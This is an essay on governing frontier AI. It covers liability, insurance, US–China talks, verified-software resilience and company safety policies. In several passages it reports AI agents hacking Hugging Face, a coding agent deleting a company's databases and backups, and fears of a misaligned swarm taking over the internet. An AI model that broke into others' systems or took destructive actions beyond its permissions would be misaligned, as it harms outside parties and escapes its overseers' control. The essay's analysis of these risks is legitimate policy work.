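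California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models above 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would not cover the firm's model. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's or user's control, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Like the EU's AI Act, neither law restricts agency as such. A developer that tests its model, publishes its plans and reports incidents may make the model as autonomous as it likes, though in Europe it must also reduce serious risks.

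Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, and states are legislating instead, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The main House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would also apply only above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its first version would have barred states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, one of the bill's two sponsors published an outline that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

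According to Lau and colleagues, one change in the revised bill would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This would make a particular kind of autonomous work a reason for oversight, regardless of how much computation it used. But the bill is not yet law, its new text isn't public, and it would require companies to report the practice rather than stop it.

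### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and China have discussed AI for three years without coming close to agreeing on a broader limit than one on its use in nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says that China tends to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two sides did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Talks revived in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

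In September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese presidents agreed to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also planned a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Bessent said future talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a November speech, he announced that the dialogue had begun and said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

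The most specific result came from a meeting between the presidents in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human must be involved in any major military action. Like other rules about permitted uses, this one is hard to check, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a commander is making decisions or approving whatever the machine recommends. Petrie and colleagues think hardware might one day verify claims about military systems, but they see no easy way to stop an army from swapping the chips when a war starts. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

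In its account of the meeting, China promises more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier. Trump said at the summit that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, while China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

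Even the incident channel would first require each government to set up a system that makes its AI companies report serious incidents, according to Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy. He told VOA that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He thinks a likely trigger is an agent that breaks into websites in either country. Congress has yet to pass a national reporting law, and California's reports go to a state office, so Washington might have to rely on that office, or on the company whose agent had escaped, for the information it was supposed to pass to Beijing.

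## Could the safer design succeed with no limits on anyone else?

Governments may never agree on limits, or may agree too late. A safer design could still spread if buyers preferred it, and society could try to withstand any AI agents that remained. Neither approach needs a treaty, but both depend on courts, insurers and the companies that run essential services.

### The buyer's condition

A company choosing between an agent and a safer design can compare the value it would give up with the harm it would have to pay for. It prefers the safer design when

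s × H > V

where H is the expected harm that the safer design would prevent, s is the share of that harm the company itself would bear, and V is the value it would give up.

Suppose an agent is worth £100 million to a company and a safer design is worth £80 million, so V is £20 million. If the agent would cause £50 million of expected harm and the safer design none, the company prefers the safer design only when it bears more than 40% of the harm. If it bears 30%, switching would save it £15 million but cost it £20 million, so it keeps the agent, even though switching would make society as a whole £30 million better off.

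A company bears nearly all of the harm it does to itself, so it has reason to prevent that harm even if no law requires it to. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the databases and backups of a software company, PocketOS, in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that market forces already encourage care over small risks and accidents involving a company's own products.

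Outsiders harmed by an agent have a harder time getting compensated. They must find out whose agent did the damage, win in court, and have suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates. If the first two steps each have a 50% chance of success and the law covers 80% of the loss, the company bears only 20% of the harm on average, half of what the example requires. Whether the buyer or the developer is liable matters less, because a developer that expects to pay damages will raise its price.

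### Why catastrophe breaks the condition

An expected harm of £50 million could mean a one in ten chance of £500 million in damage, or a one in 200,000 chance of £10 trillion. A firm worth £5 billion can pay for the smaller disaster in full. For the larger one it can pay at most £5 billion, so its expected bill is £25,000, or 0.05% of the expected harm. It would have to be worth £4 trillion to cover 40%. Lawyers call a firm that can't pay for the damage it causes *judgment-proof*. Trout adds that the race for market share and the hope of a government bailout also weaken AI companies' reasons to take care.

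Insurance raises the limit, but not enough to cover the largest losses, and no institution can insure against extinction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by a company that insures AI, estimates that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers and that much larger ones are all but uninsurable.

One proposal is to learn from how American nuclear power is insured. Insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. Sharing the cost of accidents gives companies a reason to police one another. But the industry's share is capped, so the same gap remains for the largest disasters.

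The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a cleverer remedy, making companies pay extra for near misses. If courts expected 10,000 near misses for every £10 trillion catastrophe, they could add £1 billion to the damages for each near miss, which the firm in the example could afford. But the amount depends on a ratio nobody knows, and a company would spend a great deal on lawyers to argue that there are a million near misses per catastrophe rather than 10,000.

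### What the law makes companies pay

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Weil writes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that if a human employee had done this, OpenAI would have been liable even if the company had hired and trained that person carefully. An AI agent isn't legally an employee, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI was negligent. It would have to establish what counts as reasonable care in a field where developers can't verify that their own models are aligned, and where the developer holds most of the evidence.

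Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but could not identify the model behind the attack until OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not sue for now, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. The next victim may have a stronger case, because a developer can no longer easily claim that nobody could have foreseen such an attack. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that by the end of September, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question.

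Strict liability would remove the need to prove negligence. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, compares advanced AI to blasting rock with dynamite, which stays dangerous however careful the crew is. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the customer using it might share liability, which would directly raise the customer's share. Several US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that strict liability might not work, could discourage open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

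The European Union has gone further, but mostly for consumers. From 9 December 2026, new rules treat software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable for defects without proof of fault. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that a missing security update can count as a defect, and that courts can presume a defect if a company withholds evidence. But only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for purely financial losses. The rules would therefore give nothing to a company whose servers an agent had broken into, or to a bank's client whose agent made a bad trade. JPMorgan already makes the client bear the losses from its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

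The European Commission had also proposed a directive on AI liability, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded a replacement, while the centre-right opposed more regulation, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. For now, the law has done least about damage to other companies' systems, the kind of harm that agents caused in 2026.

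### What insurers reward

Insurance can lead a buyer to choose either the agent or the safer design, depending on how the premium is set. In the example, a company that bears half the harm expects to pay £25 million if it uses the agent, so it chooses the safer design. If an ordinary policy covers four-fifths of that, and the premium is the same whether or not the company uses the agent, the company expects to pay only £5 million itself and chooses the agent. An insurer that charged an extra £20 million for the agent would restore the original incentive.

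Most policies have been closer to the flat premium. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" coverage, meaning policies that cover AI losses without mentioning or pricing them. But in January, the body that drafts standard American policies released its first exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, and Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported growing interest in them by July.

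When an insurer excludes AI losses from a policy, the buyer has to bear them. This should make the safer design more attractive, but only if the buyer notices the exclusion. Erin Kenneally, who founded a company that supplies data to insurers, says many businesses have lost cover for AI without realising it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

Most cyber insurers, by contrast, were clarifying after the summer's breaches that existing policies covered AI rather than excluding it, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. But cover can be limited, as in Infosecurity Magazine's example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. A policy may pay nothing in a case like PocketOS, where the agent used valid credentials and there was no intruder.

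Insurers worry most about one faulty model hurting many customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. The fear is realistic because three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Insurers therefore have a reason to prefer variety among AI systems, which might help a newcomer such as LawZero.

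Some insurers do check the product. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla, a specialist in AI cover, tests models before insuring them and refuses anything related to medical diagnostics. A proof certificate or a good guardrail could earn a discount from an insurer like this. But an ordinary agent that had become more reliable could earn one too, because an insurer wants fewer claims and has no particular interest in how the developer achieves that.

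### What buyers did after the incidents

In safety-critical sectors, a purchasing rule can let the safer design win even if it performs worse. If a health service requires a proof for the software in its infusion pumps, a supplier without one loses the contract however well its product performs. Electrical equipment offers a precedent. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test it for fire hazards and came to use the laboratory's mark to decide what to insure. Governments later wrote the mark into law. Trout and colleagues want governments to recognise good private standards for AI agents in the same way, including in their own purchasing.

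There is little evidence that the incidents of 2026 changed what customers buy. Their clearest commercial effects so far have been on insurers' wording and lawyers' workloads. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors. But corporate spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, and a company that adopts agents slowly hasn't chosen a different design.

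Fear of AI attacks may even increase demand for the strongest agents. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Mythos, compared with 258 in all of 2025. A company in Mozilla's position wants the agent that finds the most bugs, so a safer one that finds half as many would be a poor substitute. Mozilla can check each bug itself, so it has little need for a guarantee about the agent.

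### Winning a sector

If every hospital and power grid chose verified systems, patients would be safer and the power supply more reliable. But an unverified agent run by an advertising firm or a criminal would still be free to act.

Customers may have little to do with whether an agent causes harm, as the Hugging Face attack shows. OpenAI was testing the agents involved and was not selling them to anyone, and Hugging Face had not bought them. A change in what customers wanted would not have directly prevented the attack, because the buyer's condition does not apply to a developer experimenting on its own servers. For the developer, the value of running the agent includes whatever the test contributes to its next product.

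As liability pushes established companies towards safer designs, the remaining agents will increasingly belong to people who are too poor to be worth suing, live beyond the reach of the courts or intend to commit crimes. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that corporate liability does not cover agents with no owner. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse and cannot replace the police.

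Adoption of the safer design in the right sector would still make the remaining agents less dangerous. For example, if a power grid operator chose verified software for its own reasons, the grid would also be harder for someone else's agent to attack.

### How much verified software would help

The case for resilience starts with the fact that defenders don't need anyone's permission. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised the name *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, for a strategy of speeding up technologies that favour defence. Better security works against a rogue agent, a hostile state or a teenager, even if the defender doesn't know which will attack. ARIA has adopted a version of this strategy, and AI should make the proofs it requires much cheaper. Ammann's list of possible applications includes cryptographic libraries, operating-system kernels,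 medical devices and wastewater plants.

Proofs help most directly against cyberattacks, because a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including ones no attacker has found yet. But an attacker usually needs only one way in. Suppose a network has 50 possible entry points, each with the same independent chance of containing a flaw the agent can exploit.

| Chance that each entry point has a usable flaw | Chance that the agent gets in |
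|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 92% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

Halving the number of flaws barely helps, while a hundredfold reduction stops almost every attack. Work on resilience therefore does little good if it stops early. An operator that verified 45 of the 50 entry points and left the others at 10% would still face a 41% chance of a break-in. Defenders can lower the risk by dividing a network into compartments, so that an agent has to get through several barriers.

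Some attacks don't need a software flaw. The agent at PocketOS had a digital key with too many permissions, and a formally verified database would have carried out the same deletions.

Finding and fixing bugs is faster than proving that none remain, and may do more good in the next few years. Anthropic gave operators of critical infrastructure early access to its Mythos model so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. This seems sensible, but the operators had that head start only because Anthropic held the model back from the public. If a rival had released an equally capable model the same week, attackers could have started at the same time.

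### Threats that proofs barely touch

Persuasion bypasses the software. The engineering firm Arup lost $25.6 million to a deepfake fraud in which, according to Infosecurity Magazine, everyone except the victim was synthetic. Verified digital signatures could help expose an impostor, but they wouldn't stop an AI that openly identifies itself and is very good at persuading people.

Proofs can protect the safeguards against biological weapons. A DNA synthesis company could verify that nobody can switch off its screening software, but whether the software recognises a new pathogen depends on biology, which that proof doesn't cover. Once a pathogen is spreading, society needs detection, vaccines and clean indoor air. Ammann's list includes epidemiological models and vaccine supply chains, and better planning could save many lives in an outbreak. The stakes are much higher than in most cyberattacks.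 Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone.

People can lose control gradually, without any attack, as companies and governments hand over one decision after another because AI makes them faster or better, until people can no longer take the decisions back. Verified software could speed this up. Ammann hopes that proofs will let people trust AI in areas where a human must now oversee every step, which would remove one of the reasons for keeping the human. She recognises the danger, and part of the programme studies how institutions can adopt the technology without losing the means by which people hold them accountable. That research may be very valuable, but it draws on social science and cannot be done with a proof checker.

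### Is resilience enough?

Sceptics of resilience doubt that defenders can keep up. An attacker can use a new model the day it is released, but a water company may take years to replace its control software. Leahy and Aguirre want legal limits first and would not rely on defences alone. Firewalls would also not help much against an AI that had already taken control.

Its advocates can reply that imperfect defences can still be worthwhile, and that society can also prepare for the aftermath of an attack. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks of 11 September 2001 did about $56 billion of direct damage to life and property in today's money, but cost the economy some $150 billion. Fear caused most of the difference. Insurers also withdrew cover for terrorism, which grounded aircraft and halted construction until the government stepped in. A government could promise such support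 for AI disasters in advance, which would help whether the cause was a cyberattack or an engineered disease.

Which side is right depends on how capable the attacking agents are. Hardening could prevent a large share of the harm from agents like those of 2026, which exploit ordinary flaws in ordinary software. But a superintelligence could choose among hacking, persuasion and biology, so closing one route might only lead it to use another. Resilience could therefore make the next few years much safer without ending the acute risk period.

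Even useful defences will not be adopted automatically, because a company will buy one only if it saves the company more than it costs. Suppose a verified firewall would cost a water company £2 million and prevent £10 million of expected harm. If nine-tenths of that harm would fall on households and businesses without water, the company would save only £1 million and would not buy it. A government could fix this by paying for the firewall or requiring it. Unlike a limit on AI agents, either policy would protect the country's water supply even if no other country adopted it.

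## Do the leading AI companies' plans solve the same problem?

The strongest AI agents come from a few companies that intend to make agents safe rather than replace them with something weaker. They train the most capable model they can, test it for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as the dangers grow. Even if Anthropic's safeguards all worked as promised, another company's agent could still cause a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, that the overall risk depends on several developers. The companies' plans therefore also depend on governance, though perhaps less than the alternatives do.

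### What Anthropic no longer promises

In earlier editions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause the development and deployment of more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance. As an exception, a footnote in the October 2024 edition let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

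Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment but did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic cited a "collective action problem", arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

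The argument is sound only if staying in the race reduces risk more than pausing would. Suppose five developers each add two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, for a total of ten. If one pauses and can no longer help the others, the risk falls to eight. If it stays, its research must cut every developer's risk by more than a fifth to bring the total below eight. A leading company's research might achieve this, but that would be a large effect for one company to have.

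The new policy separates what Anthropic will do "regardless of what any other company does" from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most at the highest threshold, which a model reaches when it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic promises that, at that threshold, it will do ambitious security research, log all critical work on its AI, test its models' alignment, and publish reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

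Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter. Every developer should make a strong argument that no one, not even a leading state or an insider such as the chief executive, could steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models could not cause one by acting on their own. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this standard alone. An agreement would also make the standard easier to meet, because companies inside a credible safety regime would not need to protect their models from one another.

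An appendix on competitors sets out when Anthropic would still delay:

| Anthropic's situation | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |
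| A rival with weaker safeguards is ahead or close behind | No delay |

Anthropic doesn't list the last situation, but it follows from the other two. The promise lapses if even one careless rival is close, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. If Anthropic had four close competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of showing strong safeguards, the chance that all four would do so is only about 41%.

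This is a sensible policy for a player in a stag hunt, since it means cooperating when there is good evidence that others will. But if every company followed it, each might wait for the others to provide the evidence. Anthropic says it will invest in demonstrations of its own safety that outsiders can understand, which might give other companies the evidence they are waiting for.

Anthropic's new policy lets the company go ahead even if part of its reason is that other developers' systems pose the danger anyway, but it must explain this reasoning in a public report. The report must compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

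The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so it goes too far to conclude, as some did, that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. But the company withdrew the pledge before a careless rival had tested it, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on companies to stop alone. The July 2026 edition of the policy still has the appendix on competitors.

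### What OpenAI and Google say about careless rivals

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

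The condition about overall risk becomes weaker if several companies use it in turn. Suppose a careless release creates a 10% risk of severe harm, and each later company considers it acceptable to raise the existing risk by a tenth. The second company raises it to 11% and the third to 12.1%. By the fifth, the risk is about 14.6%, almost 50% higher than the original, although no company thought it had changed the risk much.

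OpenAI may revise the exception, since it was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. Mainstream plans therefore have a safety tax too, though a much smaller one than the doubling that Wiblin estimated for a guardrail as capable as the agent.

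Google DeepMind's position in 2025 was similar but more general. In that year's Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would benefit society much less if only some developers adopted them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Google has since added warning tiers below some of its red lines and raised its security level for three types of dangerous capability, according to Rijo (2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*).

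DeepMind researchers also left most of the coordination problem out of their main technical plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, divides the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact so that changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. A race between companies fits this description well. Leaving it out is reasonable in a technical paper, but the plan could then meet its technical goals while the race continues, as could the plan in the 2025 paper on Scientist AI.

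### From a letter to an accord

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Kaplan, who also signed, had defended the end of Anthropic's pause pledge in February by citing the lack of much the same thing the signatories were now requesting.

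Fortune (2026) found the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the political climate. Anthropic had just suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of another after officials raised concerns. The American government could evidently hold back a model, but it had few public rules about when it would.

The attack on Hugging Face that month made the subject more urgent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to strengthen its defences.

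Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a fuller proposal on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
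2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. This alone doesn't slow Anthropic down, so it is the least demanding of the steps. But it may be the right place to start, because evaluators can tell rivals whether a company is keeping its promises. Amodei calls it the key to verifying any agreement on pace.

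Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Altman agreed within hours and that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace that day. The critic Dave Karpf was more suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

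On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

Companies also slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* later explained how the company contains models during research and monitors them afterwards. Google kept its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar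 el ritmo*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and alignment.

These pauses are evidence that competition doesn't make all unilateral restraint impossible. But they lasted weeks, while Dalrymple's original bargain required about ten years. A developer that withholds a finished model can also still use it to build the next one.

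### Where the proposals stand in December

On 30 November, several of the companies again asked for limits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five elements, summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*: risk assessments, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model may help develop its successor, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further.

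Amodei suggests a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. If a company built a new generation of models every six months, a 90-day wait could lengthen the cycle by half, whereas 14 days would lengthen it by about 8%. Anthropic seems willing to accept the shorter delay on its own but not the longer one.

OpenAI made a different proposal the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. It argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, even if the AI is perfectly aligned. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI said its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost" and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

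It proposes basing the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a one-in-ten probability has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor has a lower one. Perplexity is easier to measure than intelligence, and OpenAI has begun to publish its own progress despite the commercial sensitivity. But perplexity has the same weakness as training compute, because it doesn't change when a haulage firm turns a question-answering model into an agent.

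A limit on perplexity might constrain Scientist AI more than its rivals, since Scientist AI is designed to predict well. LawZero would have to hope that regulators gave more weight to the other tests. OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model, and an honest predictor might do well on that test.

Publishing perplexity could also make the race more dangerous, if Armstrong and colleagues are right that risk rises when rivals know one another's capabilities. Rivals can learn from OpenAI's figures how far ahead it is, but not whether it is following the rules. Embedded evaluators are better suited to checking compliance, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly to protect intellectual property.

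Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body within the US government, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the body would evaluate whether models are dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are", as Mowshowitz reports in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Hassabis also supports British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep people in control of AI.

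Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance and small developers can't. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think the plan is too weak and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. The companies don't agree on a method either. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman recently took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to accept one.

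### Plans A to D

Proposals like these are easier to compare by how much political will they need. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sorted plans this way in a 2025 post, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. He asks which plan would be best at each level of will, rather than in an ideal world. The last column below applies his scale to the proposals in this debate.

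| Plan | How much will there is | Time it buys for safety | Proposals that need roughly this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries make a strong agreement that mostly ends the race | About ten years | Dalrymple's original bargain, Aguirre's limits, MIRI's treaty, cognitive emulation |
| B | The US government treats its companies' lead as a top security priority | One to three years | Amodei's proposed law, with controls on chip exports |
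| C | The leading company spends much of its lead on safety | Months | Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead |
| D | The leading company does little, but a small group of its employees takes the risk seriously | Hardly any | Cheap monitoring, an early version of LawZero's guardrail |

It is hard to say how much political will Scientist AI needs, because that depends on its safety tax. If the finished agent is as capable as Bengio expects, a company might adopt it under Plan C. If it is years behind, its developers need Plan A. ARIA's current programme mostly doesn't depend on political will, since a water company can buy a verified firewall regardless.

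Amodei's proposals are mainly a Plan B. He thinks even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He also wants to talk to China, but he considers stopping the development of AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country joined it. Without an answer, it is hard to tell whether Amodei rejects Plan A because he thinks it is impossible or because he doesn't want it.

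Plan B might need less from China than many people assume. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. When American companies hold back a model, their Chinese rivals have less to copy. If ChinaTalk is right, Scher and colleagues may be too pessimistic about how soon a Chinese company would catch up during an American pause, and the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for a treaty.

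The company plans lose less than most of the alternatives when political will falls short. A company that hoped for two extra years and gets two months can still use them to test its models more carefully. Two extra months would not have been enough to finish cognitive emulation, and a half-built world model cannot support a guarantee. LawZero's early guardrail is an exception, because companies can add it to the agents they already have.

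### A conditional need and a constant one

The companies' plans and the alternative designs need coordination under different conditions. The companies keep the strongest design they know how to build, so they need other developers to hold back mainly if aligning it proves hard or slow. An alternative design has a safety tax from the beginning. Unless that tax is close to zero, its developers need others to hold back even if ordinary AI turns out to be easy to align.

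In a simple model, a careful developer leads its careless rivals by L months, and its route to a safe system takes T months longer than theirs takes to an unsafe one. To finish first, it needs its rivals to lose

max(0, T − L)

months. Suppose the lead is seven months. For a mainstream developer, T is the time it spends on alignment. For the alternative, suppose T is always 24 months, because the design is slower to build but needs no further alignment work.

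| Time that alignment takes | Restraint the mainstream plan needs | Restraint the alternative needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 17 months |
| 12 months | 5 months | 17 months |
| 60 months | 53 months | 17 months |

The mainstream plan needs no restraint to finish first if alignment is easy, but more than four years of it if alignment is very hard, about three times as much as the alternative. Someone who gave the three cases chances of 50%, 30% and 20% would expect the mainstream plan to need about 12 months on average. That is less than the alternative's 17, but most of it comes from the very hard case, the only one in which governments would have to hold back the race for years. An alternative is worth more to someone who thinks that case is likely.

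The comparison also depends heavily on how long the alternative takes. If Scientist AI set its developers back by only six months, they would need no restraint in any of the three cases, which is why Bengio's claim of equal capability matters. If the setback were ten years, the alternative would need more restraint than the mainstream plan even if alignment were very hard.

Even if the first developer to finish builds an aligned AI, a careless or malicious developer could still finish second. Amodei replies that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against badly built ones. This favors the mainstream plan, because its safe systems would also be the strongest available, while a safe but weaker system might not be able to stop a rogue agent. But even a very capable defender may not be able to contain an engineered pathogen after its release.

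Restraint can also be harder to secure when a plan needs it only under certain conditions. Supporters of a slower design know from the start that they need restraint, so they can ask for it years in advance. A company that expects alignment to be easy may discover that it is hard only when its models are already dangerous and its rivals are a few months behind. Governments would then have to negotiate, write rules and install inspection equipment in the time left. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for governments to prepare those tools before anyone knows whether they will need them, which seems wise.

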